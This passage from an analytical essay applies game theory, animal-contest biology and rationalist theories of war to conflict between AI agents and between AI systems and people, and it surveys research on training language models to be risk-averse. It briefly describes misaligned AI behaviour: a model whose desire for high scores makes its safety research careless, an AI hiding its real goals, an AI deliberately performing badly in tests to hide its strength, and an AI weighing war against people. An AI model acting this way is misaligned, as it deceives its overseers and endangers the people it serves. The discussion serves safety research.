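Alex Mallen defends the idea today but suggests a more limited use for it in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026). Developers train AI systems on scored tasks, and a system may come to want high scores for their own sake. Mallen argues that developers should consider satisfying such easily satisfied wants as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously, and as long as doing so doesn't make the AI less useful or substantially risk giving it more ambitious unintended goals. His central case is an AI that mostly wants to help and couldn't yet overpower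 its developers, but whose desire for high scores makes its safety research careless. Mallen still treats preventing unintended goals as the first line of defence. That seems right, because satisfying a want works only if developers know what the AI wants.

### When a rival's losses count as gains

So far the agent has cared only about its own outcome. If it also cares about its rival's, the calculation should include the rival's losses. Suppose the battery designer faces the same losses from fighting as the chess player. If the chess player moves to the solar farm, the designer keeps the whole supply, worth 100. If the chess player attacks, the designer has a 40% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.4 × 80 − 0.6 × 60 − 10 = −14. An attack therefore leaves the designer 114 units worse off on average.

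A fairly mild dislike of the designer is enough to make the chess player attack. Its own expected gain from the attack is 14, compared with 30 from the solar farm. If it values each unit the designer loses at 0.15 of a unit of its own, the attack is worth 14 + 0.15 × 114 = 31, and it attacks. Mild concern for the designer can also prevent an attack that a purely selfish chess player would make. With an 80% chance of winning, the chess player's expected gain from attacking is 42 and the designer's expected loss is 142. If the chess player counted each unit the designer lost as a loss of 0.1 to itself, it would value the attack at about 28 and choose the solar farm.

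Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* calls preferences that make fighting more attractive "conflict-prone". Examples are spite, risk-seeking and unforgivingness. An unforgiving agent would rather keep punishing its opponent indefinitely than accept a settlement other than the one it wanted. If two unforgiving agents want different settlements, neither has any reason to stop. Clifton thinks agents are unlikely to find conflict completely costless, but milder conflict-prone preferences still matter because they leave fewer outcomes that an agent prefers to fighting. This makes wars from other causes, such as hidden information, more likely.

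An AI could learn in training to value a rival's losses if its developers judged it against other agents. Suppose two agents in a training exercise can share a power supply and produce 50 units of work each. If one attacks, it produces 30 and its victim 10. Developers who reward output will favour agents that share, but those who keep whichever agent finishes ahead will favour the attacker, even though it produces 20 units less than it would by sharing. The effect depends on the number of competitors. If 100 agents were compared with their average, an attacker that produced 30 while almost all the others produced 50 would fall behind.

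Clifton argues for this by analogy with evolutionary models in which natural selection favours spite. Spiteful preferences could also come from human data, if an AI learns from people's quarrels without correcting for biases that those people would reject. The first possibility suggests a fairly practical remedy. Developers could look for training exercises that reward harming rivals and remove them, provided this doesn't make the agents less competent.

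### Training an AI to be risk-averse

Thornley and MacAskill suggest several ways to make an AI risk-averse. Developers could write the trait into the document that describes how the AI should behave, or train the AI on correct answers to hypothetical gambles. They could also offer it gambles for real money and let it spend its winnings, within limits.

Their most unusual proposal builds payments into ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an AI does tasks and a scoring program rewards its successes. The developers pay the AI for each reward and set the amounts so that equal rewards bring equal increases in CARA utility. Suppose α = 0.01 and each success adds 0.1 in utility. The first success then pays $10.54 and the ninth pays $69.31, because a richer agent needs more money for the same increase in utility. An AI that learned to maximise its average reward would also learn to maximise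 its average CARA utility, so the training would reward risk-averse choices about money. The method doesn't guarantee that the AI will come to care about the money.

Developers can only afford to train on small gambles, so Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution learned on them would carry over to enormous stakes. They compared the simpler methods on a small language model, Qwen3-8B: training on worked answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran. Forethought describes the carry-over as substantial but imperfect.

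A second group, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), described a cautious character instead of showing examples. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, they wrote lists of first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and had each model answer open-ended questions about uncertain decisions. They then calculated how likely a frozen copy of the model, with the list in its instructions, would have been to write the same words, and trained the model to match the copy more closely. Most of the tests were choices between two options with stated probabilities, but the training questions included none of these.

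In one test question, the AI has $70,000 in the bank and chooses between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. If the gamble fails, it loses everything. A risk-neutral agent takes the second option, but a CARA agent with α = 0.01 takes the first because that option is less likely to leave it with nothing.

Dhoot and colleagues tested two models from the Qwen family and two from the Gemma family. When they changed the form of the questions, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained by the earlier methods. These figures somewhat overstate the new method's performance because they come from the best of twelve lists. On the Gemma models, the earlier methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, refusing favourable gambles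 on every question near its break-even point. Lists that described what the model was like worked better than lists of procedures, and worked examples usually made the results worse.

As a side effect of the training, all four models showed a stronger preference for getting rewards soon. This could undermine the purpose of the training, because an agent that cares less about the future has less to fear from defeat, and a promise of later payment is worth less to it.

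These results show how models answer questions about money, but not that they would pass up a real chance to attack. Thornley is also an author of both experimental papers, so the results are not fully independent. More independent evidence comes from *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), a study of 50 language models in economic tasks. It found that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest also made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. Ordinary safety training may therefore already make models more cautious, though Ouyang and colleagues warn that this could also discourage worthwhile risks.

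Risk aversion has another meaning in machine learning. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) is about improving a model's responses to the most difficult prompts. A model that responds well to those prompts could still risk everything it has in a fight.

The most serious doubt is whether trained caution would survive in an AI whose goals had gone badly wrong. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000, but they concede that nobody can safely test an AI on a real opportunity to take over the world. In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter doubted that a severely misaligned AI would still be risk-averse when given such an opportunity. The commenter also worried about an AI that hides its real goals and is too cautious to take any risk. Such an AI would never attack, but it would also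 refuse every deal, because accepting one would reveal what it wants.

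## Why avoidance pays only against some opponents: the hawk-dove game and animal contests

The break-even formula assumes that the rival's behaviour is fixed, in this case that the battery designer always defends the dam. If the designer would have backed down, attacking it would have used few resources. And if the designer learns that the chess player always backs down, it has a reason to attack.

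Biologists worked out how such choices interact while trying to explain why animals hold back in fights. In many snake species, rival males wrestle without using their fangs. Arabian oryx have horns that point so far backwards that two males must kneel with their heads between their knees to fight. The accepted explanation was that unrestrained fighting would injure too many animals and endanger the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) objected that natural selection seldom works for the good of a species. A snake that bit its rivals should win more mates than one that only wrestled, so restraint had to benefit the individual snake too, and they found that the benefit came from how opponents respond.

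### The hawk-dove game

*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) analyses a version of the game in which two equally strong animals meet over a resource worth V. A hawk attacks and keeps fighting until its opponent retreats or one of them is hurt. A dove only displays, and retreats if the other attacks. When two hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning V or being injured and losing C. Only the loser of the fight bears C, so it corresponds to L in the break-even formula, not to lowercase c. When two doves meet, each has an even chance of getting the resource.

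The table gives the average result for the animal on the left, using the invented values V = 40 and C = 100.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −30 | V = 40 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 20 |

Doves in a population of only doves would average 20 per meeting. But a single hawk among them would take 40 every time, so hawks would multiply. They wouldn't take over completely, because hawks average −30 against each other, while a dove that runs away from a hawk gets 0.

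Let h be the share of hawks. On average, a hawk gets h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V and a dove gets (1 − h)V/2. The mix stops changing when these are equal. Subtracting the dove's result from both sides and doubling leaves V − hC = 0, so the stable share of hawks is:

h = V/C

With V = 40 and C = 100, 40% of the animals are hawks. Two hawks meet in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of encounters, and only these become fights. Hawks and doves both average 12, so no animal can do better by changing its own behaviour, even though they would all average 20 if all were doves. Injuries account for the difference of 8, since an average animal fights in 16% of its encounters and loses half of those fights.

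Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can spread once nearly everyone follows it. A strategy usually meets this condition by doing better against itself than any alternative does against it. If some alternative does equally well against it, the strategy must do better against that alternative than the alternative does against itself.

Playing hawk 40% of the time is stable for the latter reason. Pure hawks and pure doves both average 12 against this strategy, the same as it averages against itself. But it averages −12 against a hawk, where another hawk would get −30, and 28 against a dove, where another dove would get 20. A population can reach the 40% rate if four in ten animals always play hawk, or if every animal plays hawk 40% of the time.

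When the value of the prize outweighs the harm of an injury, the whole population becomes hawks. If V were 120, for example, a fight between two hawks would average 10, which is more than a dove gets by running away. Making fights more dangerous by doubling C to 200 halves the share of hawks and cuts fights from 16% of meetings to 4%. Each injury is twice as bad, but there are only a quarter as many, so the average result rises from 12 to 16.

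### Hitting back

A dove is easy to exploit because it never resists. Maynard Smith and Price used a computer simulation to test strategies that respond to what the opponent does. Two animals took turns to use a safe tactic, use a dangerous one or retreat, and each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Winning was worth 60 and a serious injury cost 100, with small adjustments for scratches and for time saved. They ran 2,000 contests for every pairing of five strategies:

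- Mouse, their name for what later became the dove, uses only safe tactics and flees from dangerous ones.
- Hawk always uses dangerous tactics.
- Bully attacks, but gives up if its opponent keeps hitting back.
- Retaliator uses safe tactics until the opponent attacks, then hits back.
- Prober-Retaliator behaves like Retaliator, but occasionally tries an attack and continues if it meets no resistance.

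| Strategy | Average result in a population of Hawks | Average result in a population of Retaliators |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 19.5 | 29.0 |
| Hawk | −19.5 | −18.1 |
| Bully | 4.9 | 11.9 |
| Retaliator | −22.3 | 29.0 |
| Prober-Retaliator | −20.1 | 26.9 |

In a population of Hawks, a Mouse or a Bully does better than a Hawk, so Hawk isn't stable. In a population of Retaliators, no strategy does better than Retaliator, though Mouse does just as well because nobody attacks it. But once Mice make up more than 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliators replace Retaliators as the main type, because they find the Mice and take their resources. Maynard Smith and Price pointed out that real populations always contain some animals too young, old or sick to resist.

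The result depends on how likely a dangerous move is to cause serious injury. If that chance were 90% instead of 10%, striking first would be worthwhile and Hawk would become stable. Maynard Smith and Parker report Gale and Eaves's finding that the same strategies have a second stable outcome, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies. Which outcome a population reaches depends on where it starts, so two species with the same weapons and prizes could end up with very different habits.

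### Respecting whoever came first

Animals can avoid the 16% of meetings that become fights if they all follow the same rule about who gives way. Suppose one animal found the resource first and both know it. Each animal could fight when it is the owner and behave like a dove when it is the newcomer. If each is the owner half the time, followers of this rule average 20 and never fight each other. A hawk among them gets 40 as the owner and −30 as the newcomer, an average of 5. A dove among them averages 10. The rule is stable because both do worse than its followers, who average as much as doves would in a population made up only of doves.

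This calculation requires both animals to apply the same rule and agree about which of them is the owner, but the owner need not be stronger or value the resource more. The opposite rule, under which owners always give way to newcomers, would be just as stable.

Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment by Gilbert on what happens when two animals disagree about which of them is the owner. Male swallowtail butterflies in California occupy hilltops, where females come to mate, and a male that arrives at an occupied hilltop normally leaves soon after the occupant challenges him. Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in the dark on his days off. After two weeks he released both on the same day. They fought for a long time and damaged each other before one gave up, presumably because each treated the hilltop as his own.

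Kummer's experiment with hamadryas baboons gave a similar result. He put a male with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while a second male watched, then let the second male in. The second male left the pair alone. When Kummer swapped the males' roles and used another female, the newcomer again held back, so a difference in strength can't explain both results. These experiments are small, however. Owners in the wild usually differ from intruders in some other way, often in fighting ability, and many biologists doubt that arriving first settles most territorial disputes by itself.

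A rule can also break down if it always favours the same animals. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, argued that when breeding depends heavily on winning contests, selection will not favour animals that respect a rule under which they always lose. He called this the desperado effect. An AI agent that arrived after its rivals had claimed every source of power would be in a similar position. Deferring to owners would gain it nothing, now or later, so it would have little reason to defer.

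### Judging strength before a fight

Rivals are rarely equal in strength, and an animal that can tell it would lose has a good reason to leave. Geoff Parker built a model on this idea in 1974. As Hofmann and Schildberger describe it, animals in the model use conventional fighting, such as pushing or wrestling, to assess each other's resource-holding power, roughly the ability to win an all-out fight.

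Suppose the larger of two animals would win a fight 70% of the time. If the larger one is sure to attack, the smaller one gets 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 100 = −58 on average by fighting and 0 by leaving.

Assessment can prevent most fights even when it is fairly inaccurate. Maynard Smith and Parker considered a population with equal numbers of large and small animals, in which large animals always beat small ones but each animal misjudges a rival's relative size a third of the time. For V = 40 and C = 100, the stable strategy under their formula is to attack rivals that look smaller, yield to those that look larger, and attack apparent equals only 4% of the time. About 2% of meetings then become fights, compared with 16% when no animal can judge size.

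Animals may need to fight a little to learn who is stronger. In another of Maynard Smith and Parker's examples, the prize is worth 10 points, and an animal loses 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 points for successive lost rounds. When the stronger animal wins at least 95% of rounds, the stable strategy is to quit after losing one. When it wins 70% to 80%, the stable strategy is to continue until the third loss. When the two are equally strong and learn nothing from a round, 28% of animals quit after one loss and 72% go on to the fourth, by which time the loser has lost more than the prize is worth.

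Funnel-web spiders test each other with much less effort. They vibrate the web early in a contest, which reveals any difference in weight, and the lighter spider retreats. Gluing a small lead weight to the back of a likely loser can make it the winner.

Red deer stags roar at each other before fighting. Tim Clutton-Brock and Steve Albon watched these contests and played recordings of roars to stags. According to Sridhar, who interviewed Clutton-Brock in 2016, they showed that stags use roaring to assess each other's fighting ability when neither is obviously larger. In *The logical stag*, Clutton-Brock, Albon and colleagues (1979) found that stags tend to avoid rivals they are unlikely to beat, and fight most often and most intensely when they have most to gain. Even so, up to 6% of rutting stags suffer a permanent injury each year. At that rate, a stag would have about a one-in-four chance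 of permanent injury over five seasons.

Animal combat is therefore more dangerous than the picture of harmless ritual suggests. Maynard Smith and Price had described mule deer as fighting "furiously but harmlessly". Clutton-Brock (1982) responded to similar claims about other deer in *The functions of antlers*, arguing that fights between rutting males of the larger species are not rare and that injuries are common. Assessment prevents fights whose result is easy to predict, but it does much less to prevent fights between equals.

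It also gives animals a reason to bluff. Maynard Smith and Parker show that a mane that makes an animal look larger will spread if it takes fewer resources than growing larger and rivals can't detect the trick. A bluffer does best if it still acts according to its real size, because it then scares off equals without getting into fights it would lose. Selection will usually favour rivals that can see through the bluff, but bluffing can persist even when rivals can detect it, especially where fights are dangerous, because an animal that calls a bluff may find that its opponent is as strong as it looks.

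### Waiting contests

Rivals that can't injure each other, or prefer not to, may instead wait for one to give up. Maynard Smith and Price defined an animal's strategy as how much time and energy it will lose before leaving, and showed that no single limit can be stable. If every animal would wait until it had lost 30 units of time and energy, one that waited slightly longer would always win. If every animal would wait until it had lost more than the prize was worth, one that left at once would do better.

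The only stable arrangement is for the limits to vary at random. The probability density of a limit x is:

p(x) = (1/V) × e^(−x/V)

For V = 40, the average limit is 40, and about 37% of animals would accept a cost higher than the prize's value. The contest ends when the less patient animal reaches its limit, at an average cost of 20 to each side. Each animal wins the prize half the time, so its average net gain is 20 − 20 = 0.

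Waiting therefore prevents injuries but uses up the whole value of the prize. The animals end up worse off than in the hawk-dove game, where they averaged 12 despite the fights. That game assumes two doves can settle quickly. If they had to wait each other out, they would average 0 against each other instead of 20, and the stable share of hawks would rise from 40% to 57%. Displays save the most when they are short or when they reveal who would win.

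Male dung flies look for mates around cow pats, which attract fewer females as they go stale, so each male has to decide when to leave for a fresher one. Maynard Smith and Parker report that departure times roughly matched the formula's prediction, and that males who left early mated about as often as those who stayed.

When one male tries to take a female from another, strength matters as well. Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker found in *Dung fly struggles* that the attacker is almost always larger than the male guarding her, which suggests that small males rarely attack.

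### When animals fight to the death

Hawks become rare when C is large compared with V, but an animal with little future left loses less by dying, so C is smaller for it. With V = 40, an animal that can expect another 100 from its future faces the same choice as before. If it can expect only 30, an even fight is worth (40 − 30)/2 = 5 on average, so it should fight even a rival that is certain to fight back.

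Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar's 1990 model of fatal fighting makes the same comparison. It also predicts that animals will stop assessing their rivals when the prize is valuable enough. If the prize is worth 300 and the animal's future is worth 30, any chance of winning above 30/330, or about 9%, justifies a fight, so learning that the rival is stronger would rarely change the decision.

*Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* adds two conditions that favour fatal fights: valuable resources lie close together, and the competitors can't leave. These nematodes are worms that grow and breed inside a dead insect, where males coil around each other and often kill.

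Many fig wasps live in similar conditions. The males are wingless and compete for females inside a single fig. Cook, Reuter and colleagues report in *Fighting in fig wasps* that males of many species regularly fight to the death there. Injuries are worse in species where fewer females develop in each fig, as the theory predicts, because each mating is then a larger share of those a male can expect.

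Moore, Obbard and colleagues (2008), in *Fighting strategies in two species of fig wasp*, cut open figs from around Brisbane and watched such fights under a microscope, then measured the males and scored their injuries. In a species of *Sycoscapter*, they saw 18 fights, which lasted 27 seconds on average. The male with the larger jaws won 14 of them, and 13 losers but no winners were injured. Opponents were no more evenly matched than pairs of males chosen at random from the same fig, which suggests that the males didn't assess each other before fighting. Each fight lasted until the loser could bear no more, and larger losers held out longer.

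Males of a second species, from the genus *Philotrypesis*, did seem to choose their opponents. In the 27 fights where other males were present for comparison, the fighters were less evenly matched than random pairs. Only 6 of the 36 fights were over an identifiable chance to mate. Moore and colleagues concluded that males were attacking weaker rivals to remove them from later competition. Theory predicts this when there are few competitors and no new ones arrive. Assessing opponents doesn't protect weaker competitors in these conditions, because stronger rivals use it to find victims. Two AI agents that depend on one dam would meet both conditions.

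Males of the parasitic wasp *Anastatus disparis* live only 5 to 8 days in the field, and *Male-male lethal combat in the quasi-gregarious parasitoid Anastatus disparis* (2017) suggests that this short life makes each mating worth a potentially fatal fight. In another species of the genus, males fight mainly over virgin females, and *Lethal Male Combat of Anastatus japonicus* (2025) found that the outcome did not depend on whether the two males were related. Sparing a brother normally helps an animal pass on its own genes, but if the brother competes for the same few females, his gain may come largely at the expense of other relatives.

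The theory doesn't explain every case. Male red grouse that fail to get a territory in autumn usually die over the winter, so they have little to lose and should fight desperately. Maynard Smith and Parker noted that more aggressive males do win larger territories, but found no obvious harm from injuries. They could not explain why grouse had not become even more aggressive.

### What carries over to designed agents

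The hawk-dove calculation doesn't depend on biology. If AI agents choose between attacking and yielding, and each does what works best against the others, then at equilibrium they attack 40% of the time when V = 40 and C = 100. An agent that can plan could also calculate its response to a particular rival. With these values, attacking is the better choice if the rival fights back less than 40% of the time, and yielding is better if it fights back more often. Animals inherit strategies that worked on average against their ancestors' rivals, but a planning agent can treat each rival differently and change its behaviour as soon as the stakes change.

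However, the ability to recalculate can make an agent easier to attack. When a hawk attacks a retaliator, the retaliator hits back because it inherited the habit. In the simulation, Retaliator earned −22.3 against a Hawk, while Mouse earned 19.5 by fleeing, but the habit of hitting back made attacking retaliators unprofitable. A planning agent under attack could compare the payoffs of fighting back and fleeing, and then flee. A rival that expected this would attack. The ownership rule has the same weakness, since an owner facing a determined intruder gets −30 by defending its property and 0 by leaving.

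Such an agent might still fight back to protect its reputation. Johnstone's *Eavesdropping and animal conflict* extends the hawk-dove game to include bystanders that watch fights. In this model, some watching is worthwhile whenever the harm from losing a fight exceeds the value of the resource. With an audience, resisting one attacker may discourage the next, which gives even a calculating agent a reason to resist. But this deterrent effect also makes winning more valuable, so an audience could encourage attacks too. Developers could instead give the agent a fixed rule to resist attacks, but an agent that always retaliated would also retaliate when it mistook an accident for an attack.

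Developers could also give all their agents the same ownership rule from the start, along with a shared record of who owns what. A species, by contrast, reaches one stable rule or another depending on its history, and the butterflies on the hilltop had no shared record. The developers' rule would still need to leave latecomers something worth having, or Grafen's desperadoes would ignore it.

The biological payoffs transfer less easily to AI agents. They are measured in offspring, so an animal's future loses value as its chances to breed run out, whereas an AI agent's future needn't lose value with age. The models also offer little insight into whether AI systems and people could coexist as different species do, because they cover only members of one species competing for the same things.

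Training can blur the distinction between inheriting a strategy and computing one. Training that rewards an agent for finishing ahead of its rivals selects for fighting habits much as evolution does, and the agent may keep those habits even when a calculation would favour avoiding the fight.

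## How a settlement can beat fighting, and how hidden information prevents it

Animals can threaten each other and back down, but they can't sign a contract. If two agents can negotiate and both know roughly how a fight over the dam would turn out on average, they can divide the supply in those proportions and keep what the fight would have destroyed.

Political scientists often start their explanations of war from this waste. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that an explanation has to show why the two sides failed to find a deal that both would have preferred to the fight, and not just that each side expected to gain by attacking.

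### The range of deals that beat fighting

Call the two sides A and B, and let x be A's share of the prize. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the fight destroys a share d. As fractions of the whole prize, A expects p(1 − d) from fighting and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). A therefore prefers a deal if x is greater than p(1 − d). B keeps 1 − x under the deal, so B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than (1 − p)(1 − d). Putting the two conditions together gives the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting:

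p(1 − d) < x < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both better off. The width of this range always equals d, because settling saves the fraction of the prize that a fight would destroy.

In Fearon's own version, fighting leaves the prize intact but costs each side something. Suppose two people are dividing $100. They can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 on average to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

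At the dam, the loss from being defeated further widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. With a 60% chance of winning, the chess player expects 14 from a fight and the battery designer expects −14. Their combined expected payoff from fighting is 0, compared with 100 if they shared the supply peacefully. Any split that gives the chess player more than 14 would be better for both than fighting.

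Yet the designer refuses to share, and it may be right to. The chess player can get 30 by moving to the solar farm, so its threat to attack, which would gain it 14 on average, isn't credible. A designer that knows this can keep the whole supply. If the solar farm burned down, the threat would become credible, and the designer would have to offer at least 14.

Fearon's result needs three assumptions: there is a true probability that A would win, neither side is risk-seeking, and the prize is divisible. The assumption about risk matters a lot. If both sides have the square-root utility used earlier, each would accept any share above 0.2, so A's share in a settlement could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. If both have squared utility, which is risk-seeking, each needs at least 0.57, and no deal is possible because the two shares would add up to more than the whole prize.

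Some prizes, such as a throne, can't be divided the way electricity can. Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because rivals can pay each other compensation, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for example, have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without a war. But a lottery only works if the loser accepts the result, and a loser that could still fight may refuse. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible prizes are therefore commitment problems, in which both sides prefer a deal to fighting but at least one can't be trusted to keep it.

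### When both sides expect to do well

Disagreement about the odds can eliminate the bargaining range. Suppose A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, while B puts A's chance at 40%. With d = 0.2, A won't accept less than 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the prize. B thinks its own chance is 60%, so it won't accept less than 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. These minimums add up to 1.04 times the prize, so no division satisfies both.

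In general, the range is empty when A's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that same chance by more than d/(1 − d). For d = 0.2 the limit is 25 percentage points, and A's and B's estimates differ by 30. The more a fight would destroy, the more the two sides can disagree about who would win and still have a settlement that both prefer to fighting. If fighting destroyed half the prize, neither side would demand more than half, even if both were certain of victory.

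Fearon thought this explanation was incomplete. Two rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so they can rationally disagree only if at least one has private information about its own strength or willingness to fight. But each side knows that its estimate leaves something out, and both could gain by sharing what they know. If A and B did this and agreed on an estimate of 55%, there would again be a bargaining range, from 0.44 to 0.64.

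The agents may not reveal their private information honestly because each also wants a bigger share. A weak agent can get better terms by looking strong, and a strong one may hide its strength because its plans work better as a surprise. Fearon concluded that private information leads to war only when combined with such incentives to hide or misrepresent it.

He illustrated this with the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew much more about what their own largely untested army could do. In the negotiations of 1903, Russia offered no real compromise, largely because it didn't believe Japan would dare attack. Japan couldn't correct this by saying its army was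 good, because the Russians had no reason to believe the claim.

### A rational gamble on war

Fights can also start between rivals that agree about the odds of winning. Suppose the prize is worth 100, A and B each have an even chance of winning it, and fighting would cost A 10. Fighting would cost B either 5 or 25, with equal probability, and only B knows which. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

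A expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a fight. B expects 50 − 5 = 45 if its cost is low and 50 − 25 = 25 if its cost is high. The table compares A's two sensible demands, assuming B accepts when it has nothing to gain by fighting.

| A's demand | If fighting costs B 5 | If fighting costs B 25 | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | B accepts, A gets 55 | B accepts, A gets 55 | 55 |
| 75 | B fights, A averages 40 | B accepts, A gets 75 | 57.5 |

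Given what A knows, it does better on average by demanding 75, although this creates a 50% chance of war. If war comes, A averages 40 and B averages 45, so both would have preferred an even split. A would choose the safe demand of 55 if fighting cost it more than 15, or if it thought there was less than a 43% chance that B's cost was high.

B can't solve the problem by telling A what fighting would cost it. If A believed B's cost was 5, it would demand 55 instead of 75, so if B's cost was actually 25, B would gain 20 by lying. B would claim a cost of 5 in either case, and A would learn nothing from the claim. German leaders discounted Russia's warnings in July 1914 for a similar reason. Their foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", but Russia went to war.

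A threat is easier to believe when a bluffer would be reluctant to make it. To make their threats believable, states build weapons, mobilise troops or stake their reputations on a promise to resist. Fearon pointed out that these signals can make war more likely, because many of them work by creating a real risk of war, which a determined side fears less than a bluffer does.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* explains how such wars can happen but does not predict which disputes will lead to one. In a reply, *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin landed heads. In the example above, A has the same information and makes the same demand whether B's cost is 5 or 25, so someone who knew only what A knows could not predict whether war would follow.

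### Hidden costs and hidden strength

What each side is hiding matters a great deal. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of economic models, distinguishes private information about how much an agent minds fighting from that about how likely it is to win.

In the gamble, only B's cost is hidden. Fighting is worth at most 45 to B, whatever its cost, and 40 to A, so both would accept half the prize. A mediator who proposed an even split could therefore guarantee peace. War is possible only because A can make a final demand, and A would rather keep that power than invite a mediator, because gambling gets it 57.5 on average.

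A settlement is harder to reach when one side's strength is hidden. Suppose the battery designer's chance of winning is either 80% or 20%, the chess player thinks the two are equally likely, and each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. A strong designer then expects 70 from a fight, a weak one expects 10, and the chess player expects 40. Any single split that satisfies a strong designer leaves the chess player at most 30, so the chess player would rather fight. Making the split depend on what the designer says about its strength wouldn't help, because a weak designer would claim to be strong.

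The weak designer will be honest only if claiming to be strong risks war. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the balance of power is hidden in this way. This holds only if the uncertainty is large compared with the losses from fighting. If the designer's chance of winning were either 55% or 45%, an even split would satisfy everyone. Agents therefore don't need perfect knowledge of each other's strength to keep the peace, and a rough measurement that both trust may be enough.

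### Would people and AI systems misjudge each other?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, applies Fearon's model to people and AI systems that have conflicting goals and roughly human-level power. He thinks the two sides would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win. (The preprint gives the upper end of the bargaining range as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is what B expects from fighting. The formula derived above gives the correct limit.)

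Goldstein first lists reasons the winner would be hard to predict. Nobody knows how to convert a score on an AI benchmark into a chance of victory. The two sides might fight over data and networks instead of territory, and chemical or biological weapons might have no effect on machines. There have been no wars of this kind to learn from. Developers can't read a trained system's plans directly, its behaviour may change in unfamiliar conditions, and it may decide much faster than people can.

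None of this is enough to eliminate the bargaining range. If two sides have no idea who would win, and so both put the odds at 50%, they have the same range as if they knew the odds were 50%. Goldstein anticipates this objection and offers three further reasons to expect disagreement. AI systems and people might draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People might be overconfident, because many assume that AI systems could never be more than obedient tools. Either side might also bluff, which could have a larger effect when the other side can't easily measure the bluffer's capabilities.

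Overconfidence seems the most persuasive of the three. If people were certain of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize, they would insist on 80% of it. An AI that thought its chance of winning was above 25% would prefer to fight. The claim that AI systems would weigh evidence differently is more speculative, since a system trained largely on human writing may have absorbed human habits of reasoning. Goldstein recommends designing AI systems to analyse information as people do, which would make such disagreements less likely.

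People would also have an advantage over a government facing a foreign army, because developers can run an AI system thousands of times and study what it does. This helps less if the system behaves differently in a real conflict. Bluffing is therefore a more serious worry, since an AI that expected a conflict could perform badly in tests to hide its strength.

The argument also depends on how destructive a war would be. If both sides expected it to destroy half of what they were fighting over, even extreme overconfidence about winning wouldn't rule out every settlement acceptable to both. Overconfidence is most dangerous when people also underestimate the destruction, as they would if they expected to win simply by switching the machines off.

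### Is the list of causes complete?

Clifton extends Fearon's explanations into a classification of the ways in which rational agents can end up in a fight that leaves them all worse off than some other outcome would:

- An agent has private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and can't or won't disclose it.
- The agents can't make credible promises to keep a deal. Shifts in power and the temptation to strike first belong here.
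- They can't divide the prize, and they can't settle the matter by lottery.
- They each respond sensibly to the other's strategy, but they have settled into a pattern of fighting when a peaceful one was available.
- They aim for a peaceful outcome but guess wrongly about what the other will do.
- One refuses to cooperate because it thinks the other may punish agents that do.

Of the last two kinds, Clifton considers wrong guesses a central danger and the fear of being punished for cooperating close to a theoretical curiosity. The classification is supposed to be exhaustive, apart from "a few implausible edge cases".

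The argument for this is informal. It starts with agents that have no secrets, can make binding promises that depend on each other's promises, and can use a shared lottery. An earlier theorem by Kalai and colleagues shows that such agents can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, and that the outcome is stable, meaning no agent gains by changing its own strategy. So if every stable outcome involves fighting, the agents must lack information, commitment or a lottery. If a peaceful outcome is stable and they fight anyway, they must have settled on a worse outcome or misjudged each other.

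This is convincing for agents that maximise expected utility, but many real agents might not. An AI that attacks out of habit learned in training, or that miscalculates its own losses, falls outside the classification. So does one that fights with somebody else's property. Fearon set aside wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though he thought they were very important in practice. An AI agent that risks its owner's computers and has nothing of its own to lose would have a similarly weak reason to settle.

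### Could AI agents open themselves to inspection?

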